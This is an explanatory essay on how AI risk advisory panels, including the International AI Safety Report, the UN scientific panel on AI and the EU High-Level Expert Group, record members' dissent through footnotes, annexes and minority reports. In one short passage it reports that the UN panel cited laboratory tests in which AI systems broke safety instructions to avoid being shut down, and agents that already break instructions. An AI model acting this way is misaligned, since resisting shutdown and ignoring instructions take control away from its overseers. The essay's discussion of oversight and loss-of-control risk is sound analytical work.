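# Dissent annexes and minority reports in AI risk advisory panels

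## What counts as a formal dissent in an expert report?

An advisory panel is a group of experts whom a government or international body appoints to assess evidence or give advice, without power to decide policy. Most panels publish one report in the name of all their members, and its main body is the majority text. A formal dissent is any disagreement that the panel's rules allow a member to publish inside or alongside the report. Formal dissents range from two-line footnotes to complete alternative reports with their own analysis and recommendations.

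Several expert panels now advise governments on AI risk. The United Kingdom commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to the report's UK government web page, the interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The United Nations has since set up a standing panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose preliminary report came out in July 2026. AI experts disagree widely on basic questions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper about the role of a major machine-learning conference, cites as an example that some experts claim AI will displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others expect it to be a very important but still normal technology.

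### How a panel arrives at one text

The US National Academies advise the federal government on science, engineering and medicine. Before anyone picks the committee for a study, staff and sponsors agree on a statement of task, which lists the questions the study must answer. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), which reprints the Academies' own booklets, describes the later steps. Individual members often draft chapters, and the committee argues over the draft in private. Outside experts, anonymous to the committee, comment on it, and the committee must respond to the comments but need not agree with them. Then every member and the Academies' officials sign off on the report.

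Comment rounds work differently where governments have a stake in the wording. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) describe how 195 governments approve, line by line, each Summary for Policymakers from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Velasco and colleagues consider it a drawback that governments may shape what a summary emphasises or softens. In *Governmental approval*, which draws partly on her observation of IPCC plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, De Pryck found disagreements over scientific interpretation and, where a statement touched the UN climate negotiations, ordinary diplomacy. The UN's AI panel has no such approval step, and the United Nations states on the panel's website that it neither reviews nor approves the findings.

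Panels use different rules to decide when a report's text is final. Under unanimity, every member must accept the text. Most National Academies committees reach unanimity, though the Academies tell members to seek consensus "not at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions". Under a voting rule, the text passes despite the objections of members who lose the vote. Under a chair's rule, the chair decides, which is how the International AI Safety Report began. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first editions. A writing group drafts the text and a panel of nominees from governments and the UN comments on it, but the chair has the final say on the scope, writers and wording.

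The purpose of a dissent depends on the panel's closing rule. A member whose signature the panel needs can use the option of dissenting to bargain for better wording. A member who has lost a vote uses the dissent to explain their vote. Someone who only advises a chair has no vote, so a noted objection may be the only part of the report that records their view if the chair decides against it.

It is unclear which of these descriptions fits the UN's AI panel. Its founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for co-chairs, working groups and an annual report, but contains no closing rule or channel for dissent.

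### From the disclaimer to the rival report

The weakest way to record disagreement is a non-endorsement clause, a general statement that members need not agree with every point. It names no member and no point, so readers learn only that some members may disagree with something. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states on its opening pages that it represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". A multi-author Carnegie Endowment paper on international assessment of AI (2024) includes a similar clause about its authors.

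A "some experts think" sentence in the majority text tells the reader what the disputed view is. The IPCC (2024) requires its lead authors to record scientifically or technically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. However, the lead authors write that sentence and choose whether to attribute the view to "some", "a few" or "many" experts.

A formal dissent, as the term is used here, requires a member to put their own disagreement on the record, so neither device qualifies. It can take the form of a footnoted objection, attached to the passage it disputes, or appear in a dissent annex, an appendix or closing page that holds one or more formal dissents. Under the UK procedures, members who still disagree with a near-final draft may have their views noted in footnotes or in an appendix.

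Dissenters may get little space in an annex. The *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)* of a US commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, limited a dissent to one page, even when several members wrote it together. The guidelines also required the author to be a voting member, to give a name and affiliation, and to explain the vote against a specific recommendation.

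A minority report is a full alternative report, with its own analysis and recommendations, signed by the members who reject the majority text. It is the only form of dissent inside the official process that lets dissenters choose and order their own questions. The table shows the usual pattern, but a panel's rules can change any entry.

| Form | Who writes the words | Names a member | Usual length | Place |
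|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-endorsement clause | The panel or its secretariat | No | A sentence or two | Front matter |
| "Some experts think" | The drafters of the majority text | No | A clause to a paragraph | Main text |
| Footnoted objection | The member, or the secretariat for the member | Usually | A few lines | Foot of the disputed page |
| Dissent annex | The member, or the secretariat for the member | Yes | A paragraph to a few pages | Back of the report |
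| Minority report | The dissenting members | Yes | As long as they need | After the majority text, or in its own volume |

Members can also take a disagreement outside the report. Resigning removes a member's name from the text and signals how serious the disagreement is, but it doesn't explain the reasons unless the member gives them elsewhere. A press article can explain them quickly and to more people, but it leaves little room for evidence. It can also conflict with confidentiality rules. The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, for example, keeps drafts and review documents confidential even after a report is published. A shadow report, a rival report that critics or the panel's own members publish outside the panel, can be as thorough as a minority report, but readers of the official document may never learn that it exists.

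### Who controls the words

Control over the wording of a dissent probably matters more than its length or position, though it is harder to see on the page. The UK procedures don't specify whether the member or the secretariat words the note. Under the IPCC procedures that the EPA (2016) reprinted, a body that fails to reach consensus on a report must have the differing views explained and records them "upon request", so a disagreement may not reach the record unless somebody asks.

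The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an unusual division of powers, in which an expert committee would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could add footnotes of dissenting opinion. The council could also change the report's language, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. The footnotes would record the council's opinions, so they would not help an expert on the drafting committee who disagreed with a colleague.

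A signed dissent lets readers weigh the dissenter's expertise, but it also exposes the dissenter. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-run AI programme, describes how an employee using the staff dissent channels at some US agencies can stay anonymous while a surrogate argues the case. Anonymity would be hard to keep on an advisory panel, because panels are small and publish their membership.

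It is less clear whether peer review should cover dissents. The National Academies' principles describe in detail how outside reviewers test a committee's report, but they do not mention dissents. The majority can dismiss an unreviewed dissent as untested opinion, but reviewing a dissent gives the institution a chance to press for changes.

The majority reply is the rest of the panel's published answer to a dissent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* distinguishes channels that only report a dissent to the leadership, which then has little duty to respond, from channels that must resolve it. It recommends the second kind and notes that agencies tend to use it for technical disputes. A dissent annex without a reply works like a reporting channel. Adding a reply brings it closer to resolving the dispute, because the majority has to state why it was not persuaded.

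*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how developers test AI models for chemical and biological risks, gives an example of fuller disclosure. In its invented sample text, three of eight members of a company's safety team dispute the risk rating. The sample gives each objector's reasons, then reports that three outside experts upheld the majority by two to one but called the minority's concerns technically sound. A reader would learn how many people disagreed, why, and what the company did next, even though no one is named.

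Last, the summary may or may not mention the dissent. If it doesn't, an official who reads only the summary will miss the objection, however well argued it is.

### Disagreement in the field and disagreement on the panel

The UK procedures contain two separate rules about disagreement. Reports should acknowledge where and why experts in the wider community disagree, and members of the advisory panel can have their own differing views noted. A sentence such as "researchers disagree about how soon AI systems could run a laboratory unaided" falls under the first rule, and every author can sign it because it accurately describes the field. A dissent shows that the people who produced the report could not agree among themselves. A report can describe disagreement in the field well and still leave out any dissent among its authors. The distinction is less clear when a panel member is one of the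 "researchers" in the sentence, because readers have no way of knowing that.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) do not separate disagreement in the science from disagreement among panel members. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, written days after the report appeared, they objected that the panel presented a smoothed, broad consensus despite its mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreements. That mandate concerns the science, while the non-endorsement clause they cite concerns agreement among the members. They may be right about both, but the first problem calls for a better description of the literature and the second for a dissent channel. They ask for both remedies, including a public account of what counts as consensus and of how the panel handles minority positions.

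### Findings and framing

A finding is a statement that evidence can support or undermine. Framing is the choice of questions, scope, terms and order of topics that a panel makes before it states any finding. Members can dissent over either, but the available forms of dissent do not suit both equally well.

In an invented example, a panel advises a government on AI agents in the control rooms of its electricity grid. The draft report contains the sentence "In trials, human operators caught most of the agents' errors in time." An engineer on the panel thinks the trials, at two weeks each, were too short to support the word "most". A footnote to that sentence suits her objection, because she can give her reason in thirty words and readers will see it alongside the claim.

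An economist on the same panel thinks it should have asked whether the grid ought to depend on agents from two suppliers at all. Every chapter assumes the purchase and covers how well the operators supervise the agents. He doesn't dispute any particular sentence. If he adds a footnote to the page about scope, readers get one line on dependence and then ninety pages on supervision. To show what the panel would have found by asking his question, he has to do the analysis himself, which takes a long annex or a minority report.

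Disputes over framing are fairly common. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gave space to differing views, and Ireland's panel member used it to object to the report's tone and omissions. Tucker and colleagues also ask why the UN panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in less depth.

Framing is also the part that members control least. A National Academies committee receives its statement of task and has to petition the governing board to change it, and under the UK procedures the chair decides the scope.

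### Two rival claims

One claim about dissent channels is that they preserve disagreement. Policymakers see both positions and the reasons for each, and the losing argument stays on the record in case the evidence later shifts. The Academies lean toward this view in the booklets for committee members that the EPA reprinted. They tell members that explaining the reasons for a disagreement may be more useful in the long run than unanimous conclusions too limited to help anyone, and they give each member the right to issue a dissenting opinion.

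The rival claim is that the same channels limit the effect of disagreement. On this view, the objector gets a page at the back and the panel gets credit for openness, while the majority text stands unchanged, including its questions and order of topics. The UK procedures give this claim some support. The chair rules on the substance of a dispute, a near-final version goes to the panel, and members may then have their remaining differences noted. By that stage, a dissent is unlikely to change much of the text. The UN panel's smooth consensus is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because neither its report nor its founding resolution describes a dissent channel.

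If dissent channels preserve disagreement, later panels, legislators or courts should sometimes use a dissenter's argument, and readers should be able to recall that the panel split. If the channels instead keep disagreement contained, dissents should leave few traces after publication, mostly about single findings, and later reports should keep the majority's framing. Both could also be true for different kinds of dispute. For example, the engineer's footnote might continue to have an effect while the economist's question is forgotten.

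## How have the international AI safety reports recorded disagreement?

The International AI Safety Report has had a written rule on dissent since February 2024, three months before its interim edition came out. Under the heading "Dispute management", the UK government tells the Chair to seek consensus on the Expert Advisory Panel and then to settle any remaining disputes. Panel members can have their differing views noted in a footnote or an appendix only after the Chair has taken these steps (paragraph 33).

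### Who can use the rule

The rule leaves out much of what a dissenter would want to know. It sets no word limit or deadline, doesn't guarantee a reply, and doesn't specify who chooses between a footnote and an appendix. It does help members by requiring someone to offer them the option, so they don't need to know about it or ask for it.

Only panel members can formally dissent from the report. For the interim edition, 30 governments, the EU and the UN each nominated one member, for a panel of 32. The Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, who share credit for the report but don't appear in the dispute rules. They made up more than 40 of the interim edition's 75 contributors, so most contributors had no formal way to dissent.

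This division makes some sense because writers can argue over a sentence while they draft it, whereas the panel sees drafts only occasionally (the rules require at least two meetings per report). But the Chair can overrule writers too, and a writer probably knows the research behind a chapter better than most panel members do. The Oxford proposal for dissent footnotes has the same gap.

The IPCC instead requires its lead authors to record differing views, so a minority view can get into an IPCC report even if none of its supporters sits on a panel. But this requirement covers only scientifically or technically valid views. The UK rule has no such test, and panel members can use it to object to something that isn't a scientific claim. The first view noted under the UK rule was a complaint about tone, which an IPCC lead author could probably have left out.

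### Ireland's two notes

The only known use of the rule is on page 86 of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition of May 2024. The page is titled "Differing views" and comes between the Chair's closing note and the glossary. Both of its entries are under the name of Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's nominee and one of the panel's 32 members.

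In one of his notes, Seoighe called the report's tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the text describes the future of AI as open, but worried that the wording could still leave readers thinking humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would then have less effect on policymakers.

In the other note, Seoighe asked for additions to future editions. He wanted them to assess generative AI's effects on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes from a socio-technical as well as a technical perspective, and to include the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce societal risk. He also asked for coverage of human rights assessments, which examine how a system might affect people's rights before anyone develops or deploys it. He called their absence a significant omission.

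Both notes are mainly about framing, and neither disputes a number, a probability or a claim about what AI systems can do. The note on tone includes a prediction that gloomy language would weaken the report's influence, but this concerns readers rather than AI. The request for human rights assessments comes closest to a dispute over findings. The interim report reviews methods for reducing risk, so if rights assessments reduce risk, the review is incomplete without them. However, the report was limited in advance to technical methods and explicitly did not aim to assess all societal impacts, and Seoighe was objecting to those limits.

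An appendix suited these objections better than footnotes would have, because a complaint about tone doesn't belong to any single page. The two notes total about 150 words and cite no evidence. They are in reported speech ("Noted concern that", "Requested that"), so they read more like minutes than a member's own statement. The secretariat may have condensed them from longer comments.

The report contains no reply to the notes. In the Chair's closing note, which comes directly before them, Bengio wrote that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him. He listed possible improvements for the next edition, including more on the environment and on the global "AI divide", the unequal access to AI's benefits. He didn't mention human rights assessments, education or the charge of negativity.

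Readers could also easily have missed the page. The contents list includes it, but neither the forewords nor the highlights of the executive summary mention it. Bengio (2024) did discuss disagreement in his foreword, but he meant disagreement in the wider expert community. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* covered the differing opinions on mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control, but left out Seoighe's notes, the only signed dissent in the report. One article is little evidence of how officials read the report.

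### What changed in January 2025

The February 2024 rules also covered the second publication, the full report that the UK government published in January 2025. Seoighe was still on the panel, which had gained a member from the OECD. This time the contents list has no page for differing views. The rules also let members dissent in footnotes, so the missing page doesn't prove that nobody dissented, but the footnotes to the key findings and the executive summary all refer to an update by the Chair.

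OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model after the report's writers had finished on 5 December 2024. Bengio added a two-page update, partly in the first person, on what the results might mean for the report's risk assessments. It starts on page 11, before the key findings, whereas Seoighe's Irish notes came after the conclusion of the interim report. Small daggers beside the affected passages refer readers back to the update. It wasn't a dissent, and there was good reason to make late evidence prominent. Still, it shows that the production team could attach one person's judgement to the passages it qualified.

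Some of the new wording is closer in tone to what Seoighe wanted. The interim edition already said that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. The 2025 edition goes further, warning that uncertainty can "evoke fatalism" and make AI seem like something that happens to people. It also adds that AI helps individuals and organisations be more effective most of the time, in most applications.

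The note did not necessarily cause these changes. After the interim edition, the writers received extensive feedback from scientists, companies, civil society groups and policymakers, any of whom could have made the same complaint. The writers may also have reached that view on their own. The report's basic structure stayed the same. It covers capabilities, then risks, then ways to manage the risks, and leaves AI's benefits out of scope even though it calls them vast.

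The report's scope shows less sign of change. The 2025 contents list has no heading for education or for human rights assessments, and the report again does not set out to assess all societal impacts. Its chapter on manipulation of public opinion covers a subject that was already in the interim edition.

The topics Bengio had named did get more space. The section on environmental risks grew from at most two pages to about eleven, and the one on the AI divide from one page to four. Part of this growth came from the report getting longer (its conclusion moved from page 83 to page 214), but the environmental section grew much faster than the report as a whole. Headings and page counts are crude measures, and a chapter can discuss rights assessments under another title. Still, the comparison suggests that the next edition followed the Chair's priorities more closely than the dissent, as one would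 expect when the rules give the Chair the final say over scope.

### The 2026 edition and the missing United States

It is unclear which dispute rules applied to the second full edition, published in February 2026. The 2024 rules call for a review before any further report. In July 2025, the UK government's web page for the rules still described the option to have dissenting views noted, and its change log recorded an updated list of panel members but no new procedures.

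In the 2026 report itself, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the process differently. They write that the writing team and the Chair consider reviewers' feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate". They don't mention noted views, and the contents list again has no page for them. They also describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". Taken literally, this would leave little room for objections like Seoighe's about tone and scope, which aren't technical matters. But they may mean only that the panel doesn't endorse any policy or regulatory approach, as they explain in the next sentence.

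Other small changes make disagreement among the contributors less visible. The opening pages of the 2024 and 2025 editions stated that the contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but the equivalent page in 2026 does not. The 2026 edition also softens the earlier disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the Chair or any individual contributor by adding the word "necessarily".

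The scope moved further from what Seoighe had requested. After what Bengio called extensive consultation, the team narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This removed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. For broader concerns, including human rights and fairness, the report refers readers to assessments such as the UN panel's.

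Later changes went somewhat further toward addressing his complaint about purely technical remedies. The 2025 chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" became "Risk management", with sections on institutional challenges and on building societal resilience. Again, there is no evidence that the Irish note influenced the change.

The 2026 edition's list of countries and organisations with nominees on the panel leaves out the United States, which had a Commerce Department official on the panel in both earlier editions. The other 29 countries from the 2025 list remain. The word "including" introduces the list, so it may be incomplete, and the report's opening pages don't explain the absence. Readers can't tell whether the US government disagreed with the project, lost interest or just failed to fill a seat. If it did disagree, the report doesn't record its objection, because the dissent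 rule in paragraph 33 covers only panel members.

### The UN panel's broad consensus

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Bengio, who had already run a process with a dissent option, co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report, which the UN published in July 2026, has seven domains of findings and a chapter on evidence gaps, but its table of contents includes no section for members' differing views.

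Instead, it relies on its non-endorsement clause. After claiming a broad consensus, the panel adds there that its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". If so, the panel disclosed that its members did not all agree, but not who disagreed or about what.

The report covers disagreement in the field better on some subjects than on others. Its section on the economy does this well, with forecasts that range from a gain in total factor productivity (the output that more labour and capital can't explain) of under 1% over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. It also contrasts US data, in which the relative employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by about 15%, with Danish data that show almost no effect. A footnote explains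 that the experts differ mostly over how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less over whether AI will advance.

The discussion of loss of control is much less open about disagreement. The section on AI agents states that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency, but neither that section nor the executive summary reports how far experts differ on the likelihood. Eighteen months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had stated that some experts considered loss of control within several years implausible, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity.

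New evidence could justify some of the change. The UN panel cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, along with growing evidence that agents already break instructions. But this evidence doesn't show that the sceptics have changed their minds about how likely a loss of control is. A panel that has to document disagreement should say whether they have.

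This gives some support to the complaint by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues about a smoothed consensus, though the complaint is more justified for the passages on loss of control than for those on the economy. The UN's response to their other complaint, about the panel's independence, is that the members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content. That may well be true, but a panel that is free of government control can still give its own minority no way to record its disagreement.

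The co-chairs did give their own views. The United Nations (2026) quoted Ressa in its press release for the launch as saying that the risks to societies, to security and to the human species were too high. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The release also advertised a personal message from both. Ressa's language in particular is stronger than the report's executive summary, which includes a promise to avoid undue bias towards either optimism or pessimism. The UN offered journalists interviews with the other members, so a member who thought the co-chairs had gone too far could have said so in public, but readers of the report would not have known.

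The UN report covers most of what Seoighe asked for in 2024. It has sections on the information ecosystem, democracy and education, and it recommends human rights impact assessments as an established tool for finding and reducing AI risks. Ireland has no member on the UN panel, and nothing connects the Irish notes to the panel's report. Still, if the UN and safety reports divide the work between them, as the 2026 safety report suggests, the UN report mostly meets his objection to the safety report's scope.

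The UN panel will have more chances to record dissent. It plans thematic briefs and a first comprehensive report in 2027.

### Why are there so few signed notes?

The four reports compare as follows.

| Report | Contributors | What happens when members disagree | What the opening pages tell readers | Differing views in the contents list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | The Chair decides, and panel members may have their views noted | Contributors "continue to disagree" | Yes, one page |
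| First full report, January 2025 | 96 | Same rules | Contributors "continue to disagree" | No |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Over 100 | The writing team and Chair use feedback "where appropriate" | The report does not "necessarily" represent contributors' views | No |
| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | 40 panel members | The founding resolution has no rule | "Broad consensus", with no duty to endorse every point | No |

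We can infer very little from the lack of recorded dissent on the UN panel, because its members had no known way to dissent. The International AI Safety Report is a better test, at least for its first two editions, because the rules required that the panel be offered a chance to dissent. Only one member is known to have done so.

The others may have agreed with the text. The contributors wrote that they disagreed about AI, but they could still agree that the report described their disagreements fairly. Much of the wording is easy to accept. For example, the 2025 edition's key findings include the statement that further capability advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", which hardly anyone could reject. The report also avoids policy recommendations, which removes one obvious reason to dissent. This agreement is real but weaker than it looks, because a member can sign such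 a sentence without conceding anything.

Another possibility is that the drafting process dealt with most objections. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates edits, so a member with a specific complaint has a fair chance of getting a sentence changed before the near-final version. The writers can qualify a disputed claim or add what some experts think. Fixing the tone or scope of a whole report through such edits is much harder, especially in a hurry. Bengio acknowledged that the interim edition's short schedule had forced difficult decisions about scope.

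If this explanation is right, most of the objections that survive to the end should be about framing. Seoighe's two notes fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence because both come from one person, who may just have cared more about framing than his colleagues did.

The possible consequences of signing may also have put people off. Panel members for the interim edition included officials from the US Commerce Department and the European Commission, and the UK government's chief scientific adviser. The page of differing views prints each member's country in brackets after the name. Although the report's disclaimer separates its contents from the views of governments, an objection marked "United Kingdom" in a report the UK had commissioned would probably have attracted attention. An academic nominee might have worried less about this, but would still have been the only other name on the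 page. Seoighe kept his seat for the next edition, so he faced no obvious penalty. It is harder to know what other members expected.

Edits that addressed objections, along with cautious wording, probably explain more of the silence than fear does, mainly because the rules gave members several chances to change the text before they had to decide whether to sign anything. This judgement is tentative. The panel's comments on the drafts and the secretariat's responses would show how many objections members raised, which ones led to edits and which ones they dropped. The February 2024 rules call for a process that is "open and publicly known" but don't require anyone to publish those comments.

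## What have other AI panels done when members disagreed?

Two European panels that reported on AI before the first international safety report handled disagreement very differently. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote ethics guidelines in 2018 and 2019, allowed any member to publish a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. A study commission of the German parliament, the Bundestag, published 71 dissents in a single report in October 2020.

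Members of the EU group argued about long-term risks until their last meeting, and one of them attacked the group's guidelines in the press the week they came out. The official text leaves out much of this dispute, as can happen when nobody files a formal dissent.

### A right to dissent that nobody used

The Commission set up the group in June 2018 with 52 members from companies, universities, trade unions, consumer organisations and other civil society groups. It asked them for two non-binding documents: ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI systems, and a later set of recommendations for EU institutions and governments. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, and although she wrote in her own name, she mostly defends its work.

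The group had to adopt its documents by consensus. Under the Commission's standard rules for expert groups, members vote only if they can't reach consensus. Each member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but all of them signed. The guidelines open with a non-endorsement clause much like the UN panel's, which Smuha takes to mean that the consensus covered the document as a whole but not every statement in it.

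The word "instead" probably mattered a lot, because a member who liked most of the guidelines but objected to one section had to withhold their signature from the whole document to publish a dissent. Under the UK's less demanding rules for the international safety report, Ireland's panel member could have two objections noted and still be a contributor.

Smuha argues that consensus protected everyone, because no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. That is true, but a consensus rule protects members who object to a sentence much better than members who want to include it, and warnings and prohibitions are usually sentences that only some members want.

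The group's make-up was also disputed. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies. Including lobbying associations brought the total to 26, half the group. They also counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that industry dominated the group and that no member was an academic expert on data protection. Smuha replies that the Commission wanted industry there because companies would have to apply the guidelines voluntarily.

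### How the warning about long-term risk became a footnote

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was unusually frank about its own divisions in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published for consultation on 18 December 2018. The section on "critical concerns" opens with a notice that the members had not agreed how far the listed areas really were concerns. The last part of the section, on the longer term, has its own notice, in which the group called the subject "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for comments.

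The disputed passage gives three examples of developments that might have a very low probability but do great harm:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that may have subjective experience. The draft warns that this could create large amounts of suffering, and that some systems might need rights.
- Artificial moral agents, meaning systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them. The worry was that people would no longer be clearly responsible for what such systems did.
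- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision, each version building a more powerful one. Its designers might give it human values with great care and still have no assurance that its goals would stay the same through the process.

The draft accepts that all three seemed very far off, but it argues from ordinary risk assessment that a small chance of a very large harm still deserves attention. It recommends spending money on reducing the uncertainty.

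More than 500 people and organisations commented over the next six weeks. According to Smuha, they split over AGI and moral agents much as the members had. They also disagreed about the document's tone, which some found too negative and others too optimistic. (Ireland similarly complained about the tone of the international safety report five years later.) The consultation confirmed the disagreement but gave the group no way to settle it.

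The members argued about long-term risks until the last hour of their last meeting, in March 2019. According to Smuha, most members accepted that assessing these risks was important, and the remaining dispute was over whether AGI and artificial moral agents could count as such risks at all.

A footnote in the final guidelines records that some consider developments such as artificial consciousness and superintelligence examples of long-term risk, while many others consider this unrealistic. The final text keeps a short passage on longer-term concerns but drops the three worked examples and the reasons for worrying about them. Klöver and Fanta overstate the cut when they write that, apart from the footnote, the section on long-term risks had disappeared completely.

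The group wrote the footnote together to describe both camps, so it isn't really an objection in which a member explains their own view. It names nobody and gives no numbers beyond "some" and "many". It doesn't explain why one camp was worried or why the other found the worry unrealistic, so a later reader could not check whether new evidence had undermined either position. The draft gave the worried members' reasons at some length and the sceptics' reasons only briefly, but the final version leaves out both.

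It may still have been the best result the worried members could get. Klöver and Fanta report that two other members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. The article doesn't include a reply from either, and Smuha doesn't mention a threat, so this is one side's account. If it is right, the threat to leave had more effect on the text than the right to dissent did. That would be plausible, because a dissenting opinion leaves the majority text unchanged, and the organisers of an ethics panel would want to keep a well-known ethicist from walking out.

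Industry influence doesn't explain this dispute well. Smuha observes that members often did not split by stakeholder group on the most controversial points, and the two people said to have threatened to leave were both academics.

Her other example of a controversial point left even less trace in the final text. The members disagreed about whether to include a principle of beneficence, the duty to do good with AI as well as avoid harm. The draft lists it first among five ethical principles. The final guidelines list four and omit beneficence. Nothing in the final version shows that members disagreed about including it, even though the disagreement was about what the guidelines were for.

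### What happened to the red lines

The other well-known dispute was about whether to rule out some uses of AI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, automated identification of people through face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are.

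Metzinger says that industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. Pachl gives a similar account and names Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, as the person who made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Metzinger and Pachl both lost the argument, and neither account comes with minutes or earlier drafts, but the two members have different backgrounds and their accounts largely agree. Smuha's remark that the divisions often crossed stakeholder groups doesn't contradict them, because her examples are AGI and beneficence, not the red lines. Bergmann's part in drawing up the list does suggest that industry was divided over it.

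All four items survive in the December 2018 draft, but they are now called "critical concerns", and the draft qualifies its warnings. On citizen scoring, it warns that scoring people's moral character on a large scale endangers their freedom, then asks developers to provide an opt-out where scoring is limited to one area of life. On autonomous weapons, it supports the European Parliament's call for a common legally binding position, but adds that such weapons could also reduce collateral damage. At least part of the softening had therefore happened before the public saw the draft, so the people who answered the consultation commented on a list of concerns and had no chance to say whether they would have preferred a list of prohibitions.

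Metzinger wrote that the document no longer had any non-negotiable ethical principles, which is wrong on a strict reading. As Smuha points out, the final guidelines state that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other aims. They also state that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger knew about this. In slides dated 19 March 2019 for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) wrote that the red lines had gone, and on the next line that there can be situations with no acceptable trade-off.

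The guidelines no longer included the list of prohibited uses. Unlike a ban on scoring citizens, a rule against going ahead without an acceptable trade-off leaves a company to judge whether it has found one. Metzinger made a strong point about this, though he put it too broadly.

The other side's reasons are harder to find, because the members who wanted the change had no dissent to answer and never had to explain themselves in public. There are reasonable arguments for "concerns" over "red lines". Face recognition has uses that many people accept, such as detecting fraud, which the draft mentions. A voluntary document also can't forbid anything.

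### Arguing outside the document

Metzinger signed the guidelines but also criticised them. In slides dated the last day of the group's final meeting before it adopted the text, he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and complained that their concrete recommendations had no real normative substance. In April, the month the guidelines were published, he wrote an op-ed in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, and Times Higher Education reported a speech to university leaders in which he accused companies of "ethics washing", which he described as organising ethical debates to delay regulation.

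Extracts from the op-ed appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and wrote that they ignored long-term risks. He also rejected their central idea, "trustworthy AI", as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that a dishonest company with reliable AI would behave badly more efficiently. In the same article, he called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, but also a compromise he was not proud of.

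That position is coherent, but the EU group's rules gave him no good way to express it. Refusing to sign would have meant rejecting a document he thought better than any alternative. It isn't known whether this is why he didn't file a dissent. He may also have expected to reach more readers through a newspaper.

A dissent annex would have suited the objection about trust particularly well, since it challenged the document's central term. After hearing a similar objection during the consultation, the group added a paragraph explaining that trust concerned the people and organisations around a system as well as the system itself. Metzinger evidently didn't think this was enough, but his objection appeared in a different publication from the paragraph, so few readers will have compared them.

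Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a policy manager in the group, had milder reservations. Its *Laying down the law on AI* supported the values and objectives of the guidelines but stressed that they could only be a first step. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who worked on the text without being a member, wrote on his blog that he and Metzinger had prepared some passages together near the end of the process, and that none of them made it into the final version (Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). He shared Metzinger's disappointment, but as an outside contributor he could not have filed a dissent even under generous rules.

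The European Commission gave a more positive account in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it adopted on the day the guidelines came out. It reported that stakeholders overall had welcomed the guidelines' practical nature and concrete guidance. This may well be a fair summary of the feedback, but it doesn't mention what the members had disagreed about.

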